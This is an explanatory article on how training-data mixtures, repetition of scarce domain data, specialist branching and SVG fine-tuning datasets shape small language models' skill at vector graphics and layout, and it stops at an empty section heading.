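# How training data and post-training make small language models strong in one domain: vector graphics and 2D layout

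## What are a small model, a training recipe and a vector drawing?

Small language models are text-generating neural networks compact enough to run on an ordinary computer. They trail the largest models on most tasks, but a developer can make one unusually good at a single kind of output, such as drawing pictures in code or arranging a page, by choosing its training texts and which outputs to reward. In April 2026, for example, a model running on a laptop drew a better picture of a pelican on a bicycle than Anthropic's newest model, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican* (2026).

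### Tokens, parameters and size

A language model reads and writes tokens, short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rare one, a bracket or a digit. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could follow. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Training adjusts the parameters, the numbers inside the network that fix those probabilities, and the usual objective is next-token prediction. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers

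loss = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

so each token to which the model gave a low probability adds a large term. The formula contains nothing about facts, grammar or geometry. A model picks these up to the extent that they help predict its training texts, and if those texts hold no drawing code, nothing pushes the model to get drawing code right.

There is no agreed size limit for a "small" model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) counts a model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers one user fast enough to be practical. As of 2025, that included most models below 10 billion parameters. *How Small is Enough?* (2025) sets a similar limit based on hardware, since 10 billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the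 German public sector, sets the limit at about 20 billion. Here, "small" means up to about 10 billion parameters.

The size of a mixture-of-experts model is described by two numbers, its total parameter count and the number of parameters active for each token. Each layer holds many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight at a time. It stores 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for any one token (*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, 2026). The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active count, while memory use depends on the total (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

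Neither a model's total parameter count nor the number of parameters it uses per token reliably predicts its speed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model that uses all of its roughly 4 billion parameters for every token. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 70 gigabytes of memory and produced 4,618 tokens a second, while Qwen3-4B took about 17 gigabytes and produced 12,767 tokens a second. On 256 school mathematics problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 93.75% and Qwen3-4B scored 92.58%, a difference of three problems.

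Willison's laptop model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is small only in its active parameters, about 3 billion out of 35 billion. It fitted on the laptop because the copy was quantized, meaning that each parameter had been rounded to fewer bits. The copy took up 20.9 gigabytes, or slightly under five bits per parameter. All of the model's experts have to stay in memory, even though only eight per layer process a given token. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) cut the eight to four in every layer, which lowered accuracy by 4.65 percentage points on a 2,000-question test and freed no memory.

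### The stages of training

A training recipe is the choice and order of data, objectives and settings used to train a model from start to finish. Most companies keep their recipes private. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, so it is a good example.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the longest stage. The Olmo models trained on next-token prediction over up to 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% came from web pages, 13.6% from academic documents, 6.89% from code and 2.56% from mathematical web pages. The rest came from Wikipedia and scientific papers in their original source format. The Olmo team repeated some data and left other data out. It had 137 billion tokens of code but trained on 409 billion, so the models saw each piece of code about three times on average, and it excluded about two thirds of the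 web pages it had collected.

To find these shares, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture. They fitted a formula that predicts each test result from the mixture, then solved for the mixture with the best predicted average. When they swapped in tests that stressed mathematics or coding, the resulting mixture favoured that subject. Choosing a data mixture therefore means deciding what the model should be good at, long before anyone tries to specialise it.

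Continued pretraining uses the same objective as pretraining but different data. The Olmo team calls its version midtraining and uses 100 billion tokens, of which roughly a fifth are mathematics and a fifth code. The team then trains on long documents, using 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion for the larger one.

Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. For drawing, the input is a description and the output is the code for a picture. In *Empowering LLMs to Understand and Generate Complex Vector Graphics*, Xing, Hu and colleagues (2024) compute the loss only on the response, so the model does not also learn to write the request. After supervised fine-tuning, Olmo has a preference stage, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

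In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The score can depend on whether a sum is correct or, for drawing code, on the finished picture, in which case it is called a rendering reward. Unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement learning gives the model no answer to copy, which matters because many different files draw the same bicycle. Next-token loss penalises every departure from the one file in the dataset, including harmless ones, whereas a reward based on the picture lets the model write the file another way.

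Distillation, in which a larger model generates training data for a smaller one, can be used at several of these stages. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* lists at 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on samples that the much larger DeepSeek-R1 generated. The quality of such data depends partly on the larger model's ability.

The later stages take much less time than pretraining. Of the roughly 56 days that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo needed on its cluster, about nine went to post-training, including repeated runs to find good settings. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* puts fine-tuning a small model at a few hours of graphics-processor time. Narrow data can also be very effective in pretraining if the target is narrow enough. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment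 in which Eldan and Li trained models with only 1 to 30 million parameters on synthetic short stories written for the purpose, and the models produced coherent stories.

### A drawing and a layout, written out

Most pictures on a screen are raster images, grids of coloured dots. A vector drawing is a list of shapes instead, and a program called a renderer turns the list into dots at whatever size the viewer needs. Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG) is the web's standard format for such drawings. W3C's *Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG) 2* (2023), the specification from the web's main standards body, defines it as a language based on XML, a general notation that puts labelled data between angle brackets. This is a complete bicycle:

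```
<svg viewBox="0 0 200 120" fill="none" stroke="black" stroke-width="4">
  <circle cx="50" cy="80" r="28"/>
  <circle cx="150" cy="80" r="28"/>
  <polyline points="95,80 50,80 80,45 95,80 135,45 80,45" stroke="red"/>
  <polyline points="143,31 129,31 150,80"/>
  <rect x="68" y="36" width="20" height="5" fill="black"/>
</svg>
```

The first line opens a canvas 200 units wide and 120 high. Coordinates start at the top left corner, and y increases downward. The line also makes shapes unfilled by default, with black outlines four units thick. The next two lines draw the wheels. W3C's *9 Basic Shapes*, the chapter of the standard that covers these elements, defines cx and cy as the coordinates of a circle's centre and r as its radius, so the rear wheel is centred 50 units across and 80 down.

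A polyline joins a series of points with straight segments. The fourth line of code draws the whole frame as one red polyline, from the pedals back to the rear hub, up to the saddle, down to the pedals, up to the front of the frame, and back along the top tube. The fifth line draws the handlebar and the fork, ending at the front hub. The rectangle is the saddle, and the last line closes the drawing. A browser will render this code as is inside a web page, but a separate file would need one more attribute at the top, a fixed label that identifies the format.

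The parts fit together only because their coordinates match. The frame meets the rear hub because both use the point (50, 80), and the wheels stand on the same ground because the lowest point of each is at 80 + 28 = 108. SVG requires neither match. The standard forbids some things, such as a negative radius or an odd number of coordinates in a polyline, but if the front wheel's cy were changed to 40, the file would still be valid even though that wheel would be off the ground. A language model has to keep all these numbers consistent from line to line, normally without seeing the picture. Xing and colleagues add that many models treat a number as a string of separate characters, which makes it harder for them to handle coordinates as quantities.

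Professional drawings are much harder to read than this one. Most of their content is stored in a more general element called a path, which can contain curves as well as lines. *VFIG* (2026) filtered out drawings dominated by paths because their extremely long coordinate lists use too many tokens and a single path often combines several distinct objects.

A layout is simpler. It gives the position and size of each element on a canvas and leaves the content aside. A poster 600 units wide and 800 high might look like this:

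```
title    x=50    y=40    width=500   height=90
photo    x=50    y=160   width=500   height=350
text     x=50    y=540   width=500   height=120
button   x=200   y=700   width=200   height=50
```

As with the saddle, the four numbers are the left edge, the top edge, the width and the height. The title ends at 130 and the photo starts at 160, which leaves a gap of 30 units. The button's centre is at 300, the middle of the canvas.

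### Why these formats suit targeted training

Both are plain text with strict syntax, so an ordinary language model can produce them without any change to its design. They are also easier to check automatically than essays or legal advice, because a program can render thousands of files and compare each picture with a description or a target. Developers can use the results to filter training data and to reward the model during training.

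The third reason is that ordinary training data contains little of either, so a modest addition can greatly increase a model's exposure. SVG is scarce because of how developers clean their data. Ettinger and colleagues strip the markup from web pages and keep the readable text, which removes any SVG drawings embedded in the pages. Code collections may not make up for this loss. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) lists SVG among the languages that its team removed from a large public code collection. The team also kept HTML files only where visible text made up at least a fifth of the code. Olmo's code comes from a further filtered version of the same collection, so it probably lacks stand-alone SVG files too.

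*UniSVG* (2025) calls SVG easy to gather and collected 526,000 files from two open sources. According to Xing and colleagues, models learn some SVG from web pages, which in 2024 was enough for triangles and rectangles but not for complex drawings. Two published recipes show that the amount of SVG in a model's training depends heavily on whether someone decided to keep it, though they can't establish what closed laboratories train their models on.

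### How researchers score the results

The most basic measure is the validity rate, the share of outputs that render at all. *IntroSVG* (2026) calls it the render success rate and tests it with a standard rendering program. A drawing can render and still be wrong, so the bicycle with the floating wheel would count as valid.

CLIP is a neural network that places images and captions in a common space. A CLIP score usually measures how close the rendered picture is to the text of the request in that space, though *IR4RL* (2026) uses CLIP to compare one image with another. SVG can contain written words, so a model could raise its score by printing "bicycle" on the canvas instead of drawing a bicycle. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) removed every sample with text elements from its dataset for this reason.

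When a target picture exists, researchers measure how closely the model's drawing matches it. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, while LPIPS and DINO scores compare features that a neural network extracts from the two pictures. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) class all three as measures of rendered fidelity in *Beyond NL2Code*, a survey of models that write visual code. They warn that a model can score highly on sets of template-like icons by reproducing shapes it has memorised.

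FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, scores a whole collection of generated pictures by comparing the statistical distribution of their features with that of real pictures. Lower scores are better. FID was made for photographs and works poorly on other kinds of pictures. *SVGauge* (2025) found that FID and LPIPS agreed poorly with human ratings of SVG pictures, and suggests that the networks behind them were trained on few images that look like icons.

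Layouts have their own measures, such as overlap and alignment, but neither measures whether a design is good. Overlap is the area that boxes share when they should not. If the photo on the poster were moved up to y=110, it would cover 20 × 500 = 10,000 square units, or 22% of the title. Alignment measures how far edges or centres are from a common line, and on the poster as written that distance is zero.

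Human preference is the share of comparisons in which people choose one system's output over another's. *IR4RL* showed participants a reference image and two candidates in random order, and six people judged each comparison, for a total of 1,500 judgements. Collecting these judgements is slow, so many papers instead use a network trained to predict people's choices. Its predictions are useful but should carry less weight than people's actual choices.

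### What counts as a cause

To show that data or reward caused a model's skill, researchers need to compare two models with the same size, architecture and computing budget that differ only in that factor. They call this comparison a matched ablation.

The Olmo team routinely runs a small matched test of candidate datasets. One run continues training a model on 5 billion tokens from the candidate dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text. A second run uses 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Because the token budget is fixed, the difference in test scores is the effect of replacing half the web text with the candidate data. A matched test of a reward similarly compares two runs that start from the same model and use the same prompts and number of steps, but different scoring rules.

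Comparing a specialised model with the model it was trained from is weaker evidence. It shows that the added training worked as a whole, but separating the effect of the drawing data from that of the extra computing, or the effect of the fine-tuning from that of the reward, requires further runs that remove those parts one at a time.

Comparing two released models gives still weaker evidence, even when the models are the same size. Olmo 3.1 Think and Qwen 3, both with 32 billion parameters, score 96.2 and 95.4 on a standard mathematics test, but 68.1 and 37.3 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. The 31-point gap on IFBench could come from differences in training data, architecture, post-training or the amount of pretraining. Qwen was pretrained on about six times as many tokens, and its training data is not public.

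When a model's training data is undisclosed, researchers can credit a training method for gains that came from the data. Ettinger and colleagues point to earlier studies of reinforcement learning in which a meaningless reward raised scores as much as a correct one. One explanation is that the model's undisclosed training data already included the test questions.

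## How much can domain data in pretraining do for a small model?

Mixing a little domain data into pretraining can make a 1-billion-parameter model outperform one three times its size. This happened in one of three domains in the best-matched test so far, from DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). Most developers who want a specialist model fine-tune a finished general model on their domain dataset. DatologyAI, which sells training-data services, also mixed that dataset into pretraining as a small share of the tokens, then fine-tuned as usual. It calls this specialised pretraining.

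### The same data, introduced earlier

The team trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, from the family that led to Olmo 3, on 200 billion tokens of a general web corpus called Dolma. It also used three domain datasets of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry texts, mathematical proofs and symbolic music (music written as text). In separate runs, text from one of these datasets replaced 0, 0.1, 1, 2 or 5% of the Dolma tokens, keeping the total at 200 billion.

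A dataset this small has to repeat. The number of passes over it is

E = T × δ / |D|

where T is the number of pretraining tokens, δ the domain share and |D| the size of the domain dataset. At 5%, that is 200 billion × 0.05 / 300 million, or about 33 passes. At 2% it is about 13, and at 0.1% the model sees only two thirds of the dataset.

The team then fine-tuned every model on the domain dataset alone until its loss on held-out domain text stopped falling. They tried several learning rates and warm-up lengths for each model and kept the best result. The general model got as many passes over the domain data as it could benefit from, so extra passes alone can't explain the difference.

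| Domain | Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3B model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

The reduction in loss compares the specialised model with the general one, both after fine-tuning. The saving is how many times fewer pretraining tokens the specialised model needs to match the general model's best result. For music, it needed about 114 billion tokens instead of 200 billion. The last column compares the small specialised model with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same general text and then on the domain dataset. A figure of 100% would mean that the small model matched the larger one, and on proofs it did better.

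The 133% depends as much on the larger model as on the smaller one. If the first and last columns describe the same runs, dividing one by the other shows that tripling the model's size cut the loss by about 1.1% for proofs, 2.5% for music and 3.5% for chemistry. Extra parameters helped very little with proofs, so the smaller model had only a small gap to close.

The larger model also had no domain data in its pretraining. Among models of several sizes pretrained with the same 2% share of music, the benefit grew with size and was greatest at 3 billion parameters. A larger model given the same share of domain data should therefore still beat a smaller one. When a small specialist beats a large general model, it may be partly because the large model never trained on data from that domain.

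The practical argument for the smaller model is that it generates each token more cheaply. But pretraining a 1-billion-parameter specialist costs far more than fine-tuning an existing 3-billion-parameter model. DatologyAI puts the break-even point at roughly 1 trillion generated tokens. At 1,000 tokens a drawing, that would be a billion drawings, so the saving matters little except to a very large service.

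### From loss to skill

If a model's loss on music were 1.0 per token, a 1 or 2% reduction would raise the probability it typically gives to the correct next token by about the same percentage. This may or may not improve the music it generates.

The team also ran multiple-choice tests on models trained with several pretraining budgets. With a 2% domain share, accuracy rose by up to 6 percentage points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by up to 4 points on MusicTheoryBench. Each figure comes from the best of several fine-tuning runs, and the specialised model scored higher in most settings but not all. Each question had four possible answers, so random guessing would score 25%, and picking the right one is much easier than writing a proof.

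None of the three domains is SVG, but symbolic music is the closest, since most of that dataset consists of tunes in ABC notation, a strict text format in which letters stand for notes. Like a drawing in code, a tune in this notation has long-range structure that a reader of the raw text can easily miss. The experiment shows that early exposure improves prediction in a format of this kind, but not whether it improves the finished product. MusicTheoryBench consists of questions about music, and the team didn't score any tunes that the models wrote. Testing whether early exposure improves drawings would require rendering them.

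### Why diluted repetition does less harm

A model overfits when it memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. Its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on unseen text levels off or rises. A model with 1 billion parameters overfits quickly when fine-tuned on a dataset of 300 million tokens. In the experiment, loss on unseen domain text began to rise after roughly five passes through the data.

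Thirty-three passes over the music during pretraining did much less damage. In fine-tuning, every example in a batch comes from the domain, so there is no general text to limit memorisation of individual tunes. In pretraining with 5% domain data, 95% of the tokens in a typical batch are general text. If a parameter change helps the model recite a tune but makes it worse at everything else, the loss on those tokens rises, and training tends to undo the change. The music model, already trained on 33 passes, also overfitted less in fine-tuning than the general model, which was seeing the music for the first time.

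The same reasoning explains what the team found about forgetting. When domain data made up to 5% of the pretraining mix, the loss on general text at the end of pretraining barely changed, but a 10% share raised it noticeably. During fine-tuning, the general model lost more of its earlier ability than the specialised model did. It started with a higher loss on the domain, so it had more to learn and needed larger changes to its parameters.

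Replay mixes general text back into fine-tuning. A 10% share of replay helped the general model on music but left it well behind a specialised model fine-tuned without replay. Replay may still be worth using to protect other abilities, and *Scaling Laws for Forgetting During Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* reports that 1% of pretraining data is enough for that. Why early domain data and late general data have such different effects remains an open question.

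### A formula for overfitting

Ordinary scaling laws predict that loss falls smoothly as training goes on, so they can't describe a loss that turns back up. DatologyAI handles this by adding two curves, one falling and one rising:

L_test(T, δ) = L_train(T, δ) + L_gap(T, δ)

L_train(T, δ) = A_train × T^b_train(δ) + C_train(δ)

L_gap(T, δ) = A_gap(δ) × T^b_gap(δ)

L_train is the loss on the domain text used for training. Its exponent b_train is negative, so the term with T shrinks as training continues and the loss approaches C_train. L_gap is the loss on unseen text minus the loss on training text, and it measures overfitting. Its exponent is positive, so the gap keeps growing. For domain shares up to 10%, the exponent stays below 1, so doubling the amount of training less than doubles the gap.

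Each exponent is a weighted average of a value for domain text and a value for general text:

b(δ) = δ × b_domain + (1 − δ) × b_general

For the training loss, both values are negative, and the domain value is larger in magnitude because domain text teaches the domain faster. For the gap, the domain value is positive and the general value is negative, which reflects the restraining effect of general text.

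The remaining two terms also depend on the share:

C_train(δ) = κ₀ − κ₁ log(δ + κ₂) − κ₃δ

A_gap(δ) = α₁ × δ^α₂ × e^(α₃δ)

The team chose these shapes because they matched the curves from its runs, but they have no theoretical basis. Both κ and α are fitted constants.

For a given share, the loss on unseen text is lowest when the falling curve and the rising curve have equal and opposite slopes. Setting the derivative of L_test to zero gives the number of tokens at which that happens:

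T* = (A_train × |b_train| / (A_gap × b_gap))^(1 / (b_gap + |b_train|))

Beyond the turning point T*, more pretraining at that share does harm. A larger share makes the gap grow faster and generally makes T* come earlier, so the best share depends on how long the run will be. For music, the best share was 10% in runs under 30 billion tokens, 2 to 5% at 200 billion, and 2% past 240 billion.

Another curve, aT^b + c, estimates how much fine-tuning will then lower the loss. The team fitted the formulas to runs with up to 5% domain data and correctly predicted that a held-out 10% run would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens. It also predicted, from the first 120 billion tokens, that a 2% share would overtake a 5% share at around 280 billion, which matched the full runs. Both forecasts were about music, so a developer working on SVG would have to refit the constants.

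### Which domains benefit

Specialised pretraining helps most when the general corpus contains little of the domain. The team showed this with English-to-Japanese translation, training models of 160 million parameters on 20 billion tokens and varying the share of ordinary Japanese text in the general data. As that share fell from 10% to 0.1%, the gain from adding translated sentence pairs to pretraining rose from about 2% to about 5%, then levelled off. SVG should therefore be a good candidate for specialised pretraining, since two of the open recipes described earlier remove most of it from their data.

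The overlap is hard to measure in advance. Five standard measures of similarity between datasets tracked the gains in the translation experiment, but they gave conflicting results for music, proofs and chemistry. On one of them, music was the most similar to web text, although it gained the most. Only the loss of a general model after fine-tuning on the domain ranked all three correctly, and a developer has to train that model to measure its loss.

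Very small domain datasets can lose their benefit as pretraining gets longer. The team cut the music data to 30 million and 3 million tokens. After 40 billion tokens of pretraining, every dataset size still gave a gain of at least 0.5%, but from 120 billion tokens on, the gains from the smaller sets shrank and some became losses. With the 30-million-token set, adding music only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining, at a share of 1%, worked better than including it from the start. The model overfitted to the 3-million-token set either way.

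This late addition supplied 200 million tokens of music, the same amount as a 0.1% share over the whole run. Both amount to about seven passes over 30 million tokens, so the number of passes can't fully explain the difference between them. The timing or spacing of the passes must matter too. This result also qualifies DatologyAI's general advice to add domain data as early as possible, which suits a dataset of hundreds of millions of tokens better than one of 30 million.

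### How often to repeat scarce data

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of repeating scarce data, without fine-tuning, in more than 2,000 training runs at Apple. The models had 101 to 805 million parameters. Each training mixture combined scarce data with general text that never repeated. The scarce data was German, French or Swahili text, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers or high-quality web pages.

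The best number of passes over the domain data grew with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20. The usual rule of thumb is about four, which Muennighoff and colleagues derived in 2023 from runs that repeated the entire dataset. The domain share mattered mainly because it determined the number of passes. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for one with 539 million parameters. The larger model trained on about five times as many tokens, so both shares come to about 20 passes.

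The scaling law that Sedova and colleagues propose starts by discounting repeated tokens. If r is the number of passes, a domain dataset of D_target tokens is worth

D_T = D_target × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

tokens of new domain data, where r₁ is a constant fitted to the runs. Suppose r₁ were 10. Four passes would then be worth 3.6 times the dataset, 20 passes would be worth 9.5 times, and no amount of repetition could be worth more than 11 times. The law adds the general text, which never loses value, and converts the total into a loss:

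D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + τ × D_T

L = L₀ + A / D_eff^α + γh

Here h is the domain share and D_total is the length of the run in tokens. The constant τ is the value of a domain token relative to a general one, L₀ is the loss that no amount of data removes, and γh is a penalty for a large domain share. To choose a mixture, a developer fits the constants on a set of runs, plugs in the planned run length and dataset size, computes L for every share from 0 to 100%, and picks the share with the lowest L.

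This rule is useful but imprecise. Following it wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens compared with the best share found by trial, while a formula that counts repeated tokens as new wasted 88%. The team also fitted a version that includes model size and applied it to a model larger than any in the fit. That version wasted 24% for mathematics, 58% for German, and at least 94% for French and Swahili, because the predicted shares for those two languages lay outside the tested range. The exact number of passes often doesn't matter much. In runs with two scarce domains, a wide range of pass counts came within 10% of the best possible use of compute.

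The two laws also have different uses. In Sedova and colleagues' law, D_eff grows throughout a run, so the predicted loss at a fixed share never rises. The law can help a developer choose a share, but predicting when overfitting will begin requires a rising term like the one in DatologyAI's formula.

Larger models overfitted sooner in these runs because they memorise more easily, but they always reached a lower loss first. On seven German-language tests, the 539-million-parameter model averaged 38.8% with 50 million tokens of German, and the 101-million-parameter model averaged 38.6% with 1 billion. About five times the parameters made up for having a twentieth of the German data. The comparison is rough because both models were close to guessing on some of the tests, but it is a reason not to expect domain data to replace size when both models get some.

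*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that far fewer passes worked best, about five for mathematics and fewer still for code, Wikipedia and medical text. Before repetition, its domain datasets equaled 2.5 to 10% of all training tokens, so five passes over one fill at least an eighth of the run. The 50 million tokens of German equal only about 0.5% of the smallest model's run. This difference in relative size probably explains part of the disagreement, although dataset size made almost no difference within the range that Li and colleagues tested.

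The best predictor of the optimal number of repetitions was the lowest loss achievable on a domain (correlation −0.94), with more predictable text benefiting from more repetition. SVG is hard to place because its tags are very predictable and its coordinates are not. Li and colleagues also found that the optimal number of repetitions rises slightly with model size if training tokens grow in proportion, and falls if the token count stays fixed.

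A developer can sometimes avoid repetition by loosening a quality filter to admit more data. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of web pages by quality, a set of 26 million tokens, with a much larger set from the next 9%. After 30 billion tokens of training, the loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the larger set. When they cut the sets to equal size, the top 1% gave the lower loss. Loosening the filter helps only when it greatly reduces repetition.

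### Branching into specialists

Pretraining separate models for drawing, law and chemistry would repeat much of the same general language training. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) worked out when to end shared training and split the model into specialists. They sorted a web corpus into 16 clusters by topic, trained one model on the whole corpus, then made 16 copies and continued training each on its own cluster. Training K specialists this way takes D + K × D′ tokens in total, where D is the number of shared tokens and D′ is the number of additional tokens for each specialist.

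Each token of shared training helps every domain a little. After the split, the remaining tokens are divided among 16 models. Branching starts to help when domain text lowers a specialist's loss 16 times as fast as general text does, and larger models take longer to reach that point. With a larger token budget, it is better to continue shared training for a while past that point. For models with 1.3 billion parameters and a total of 720 billion tokens, the best split under the fitted law was 340 billion shared tokens and about 24 billion for each specialist.

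On five specialised collections, including legal texts and code, these specialists had an average perplexity 9.33% lower than a single model with the same training budget. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss was about 0.1 lower. On eight question-answering tests, specialists with 2.7 billion parameters scored 0.6% higher than a general model with 6.7 billion for the same training compute, while those with 1.3 billion scored lower than the general model. Only one specialist is used for each question, but all 16 of the 2.7-billion-parameter specialists together have about 43 billion parameters.

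A toy experiment by Seto and colleagues suggests that specialists gain because a small model has limited capacity, and a specialist can use more of it for its own domain. They trained a model of 12.9 million parameters to memorise two phone books of 80,000 random entries each. When training was limited and the books overlapped by half or not at all, recall was best if 20 to 40% of the training was shared before the model was split into one specialist per book. With more shared training, recall fell because one model could not hold both books. When the books were identical, splitting only hurt recall.

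Branching fits the case for early domain data, because all 16 clusters come from the general corpus and the shared model has already seen some of each. But the method can only branch into topics the corpus contains. If data cleaning has removed the SVG files, there will be no SVG cluster unless someone adds them back first.

### Predicting a mixture from small runs

Developers usually choose a mixture by testing candidates in short runs, but when data is scarce this can lead them to a very poor choice. The recipe of 200 billion tokens with 2% from a dataset of 300 million tokens passes over that dataset 13 times. A pilot one sixteenth as long with the same share would not complete even one pass, so developers could learn nothing from it about overfitting and would favour too large a share.

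*Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by shrinking the dataset along with the run. In the example, the pilot would use about 19 million tokens of domain data and again make 13 passes. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model and a scarce set of Wikipedia articles, one such pilot came within 10 percentage points of the best share of web text, while an ordinary pilot missed by 85. However, the correction made the prediction worse for a 30-million-parameter model. A series of four ordinary pilots was also accurate, but together they used 94% as many tokens as the full run.

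With dozens of domains, testing mixtures one by one becomes impossible. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, use hundreds of tiny proxy models, much as the Olmo team did, and predict the score with a straight-line formula:

score ≈ β₁π₁ + β₂π₂ + … + β_dπ_d

Each π is a domain's share of the mixture, and each β estimates how much that domain helps on the chosen test. Earlier methods sampled mixtures close to the corpus's natural proportions, which made the effects of many domains hard to tell apart. LinMix instead gives each proxy a mixture in which nearly every domain has either no share or its maximum permitted share. It then fills the final mixture by adding domains in order of β, highest first, each up to its maximum.

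Among the experiments here, the most direct evidence that the mixture alone can change a small model's task performance, not just its loss, comes from Baniecki and colleagues. They trained 4-billion-parameter models on 80 billion tokens from 40 domains and changed only the mixture. With the corpus's natural proportions, the model solved 30.4% of the problems in MBPP, a programming test. With a mixture chosen for MBPP, it solved 44.4%. Its score also rose from 21.3% to 28.0% on HumanEval, a programming test not used to choose the mixture. A mixture chosen for school mathematics raised the score on the target test from 21.4% to 33.7%, whereas one from an older prediction method lowered it to 13.5%.

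The team trained one model per mixture, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between identical runs. The search can also take a lot of compute. By a rough measure, parameters multiplied by tokens, the 1,024 proxies for a version with 288 domains used almost four times as much compute as the 1-billion-parameter model they were meant to guide, although the same proxies can serve several targets. *CHAMELEON* (Xie, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) uses only one proxy and 0.8 hours of GPU time, but its pretraining weights favour broad domains that resemble the others, which is the opposite of what a specialist needs.

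A further obstacle for SVG is that developers can't use Baniecki and colleagues' formula to decide how many times to repeat a small collection of drawings. The formula is linear, so it gives the last token from a domain the same value as the first, and the researchers set the maximum shares so that no text would repeat in the final run. The formula can still rank domains that have plenty of data.

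## How are vector-graphics training sets built, and which choices matter?

Most small models that draw well learn this after pretraining, through supervised fine-tuning on pairs of requests and SVG files. SAgoge, with about 16 million examples, was the largest such dataset when it came out in October 2025. In *InternSVG*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model that beat much larger models of the time on many drawing tests. The dataset's size explains only part of this result, because in the team's own comparisons, scores also depended heavily on how the SVG code was split into tokens and on how much of the late training went to complex drawings.

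### From raw files to training examples

SAgoge contains four kinds of drawing:

| Kind | Files | Training examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icons | 2.8 million | 11 million | 846 |
| Illustrations | 600,000 | 1.6 million | 8,673 |
| Chemical structures | 1.7 million | 3.4 million | 1,752 |
| Animations | 61,000 | 122,000 | 847 |

The icons in SAgoge come from public websites such as Iconfont and SVGRepo. For the chemical structures, a program converted molecule records from PubChem, a public database, into drawings. Good illustrations are scarce online, so the team collected some and made more. GPT-4o wrote prompts, an image generator tuned to a flat clip-art style produced the pictures, and the tracing program VTracer turned the patches of colour into paths. Tracing helps explain why illustrations are ten times as long as icons, since it produces detailed outlines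 even where a simple circle would do. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote additional animations directly as code. Part of SAgoge is therefore distilled from larger models.

The team then rescaled every drawing to a canvas of 128 × 128 units. The center of an icon is at (512, 512) on a 1,024-unit canvas and at (12, 12) on a 24-unit canvas, but rescaling moves both to (64, 64), so a small model doesn't have to learn separate sets of numbers for the same shape. Nearly all coordinates also fall in a range narrow enough for each whole number to have its own token.

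Next, the team shortened the code by deleting metadata, comments and redundant declarations, but kept the shapes and their grouping. Next-token loss gives a comment left by a drawing program as much weight as a coordinate, so the deletions focus more of the training on the drawing itself. They also help long files fit into the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once.

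To write the instructions, the team rendered each file and had a multimodal model caption the image. The caption became the request, and the SVG code became the desired answer. For molecules, the chemical name served as the request.

Each icon yields about four examples because the team used it to teach the model several tasks, which are drawing the icon from a caption, copying it from an image, answering questions about its code and editing it. A script creates many of the editing examples by adding a rotation by a random angle to the code and writing the same angle into a template sentence. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then checks the edit by comparing the pictures before and after. Scripted edits are more reliable than captions, which can misdescribe a picture, because the script calculates the correct answer.

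*UniSVG* filtered its files more strictly. From 526,000 files, the team removed those that would not render, near-duplicates and any drawing with more than 100 Bézier curves (curves defined by a few control points). The remaining drawings, about 360,000, became 525,741 training examples. Roughly 360,000 of these train the model to draw from an image, 91,000 to draw from text, and 75,000 to answer questions about a drawing. The curve limit was meant to keep training stable, but it also excludes intricate drawings from the training set. The ablations in *UniSVG* and *InternSVG* do not compare filtered files with unfiltered ones, so they do not measure how much the cleaning contributes.

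### Tokens made for SVG

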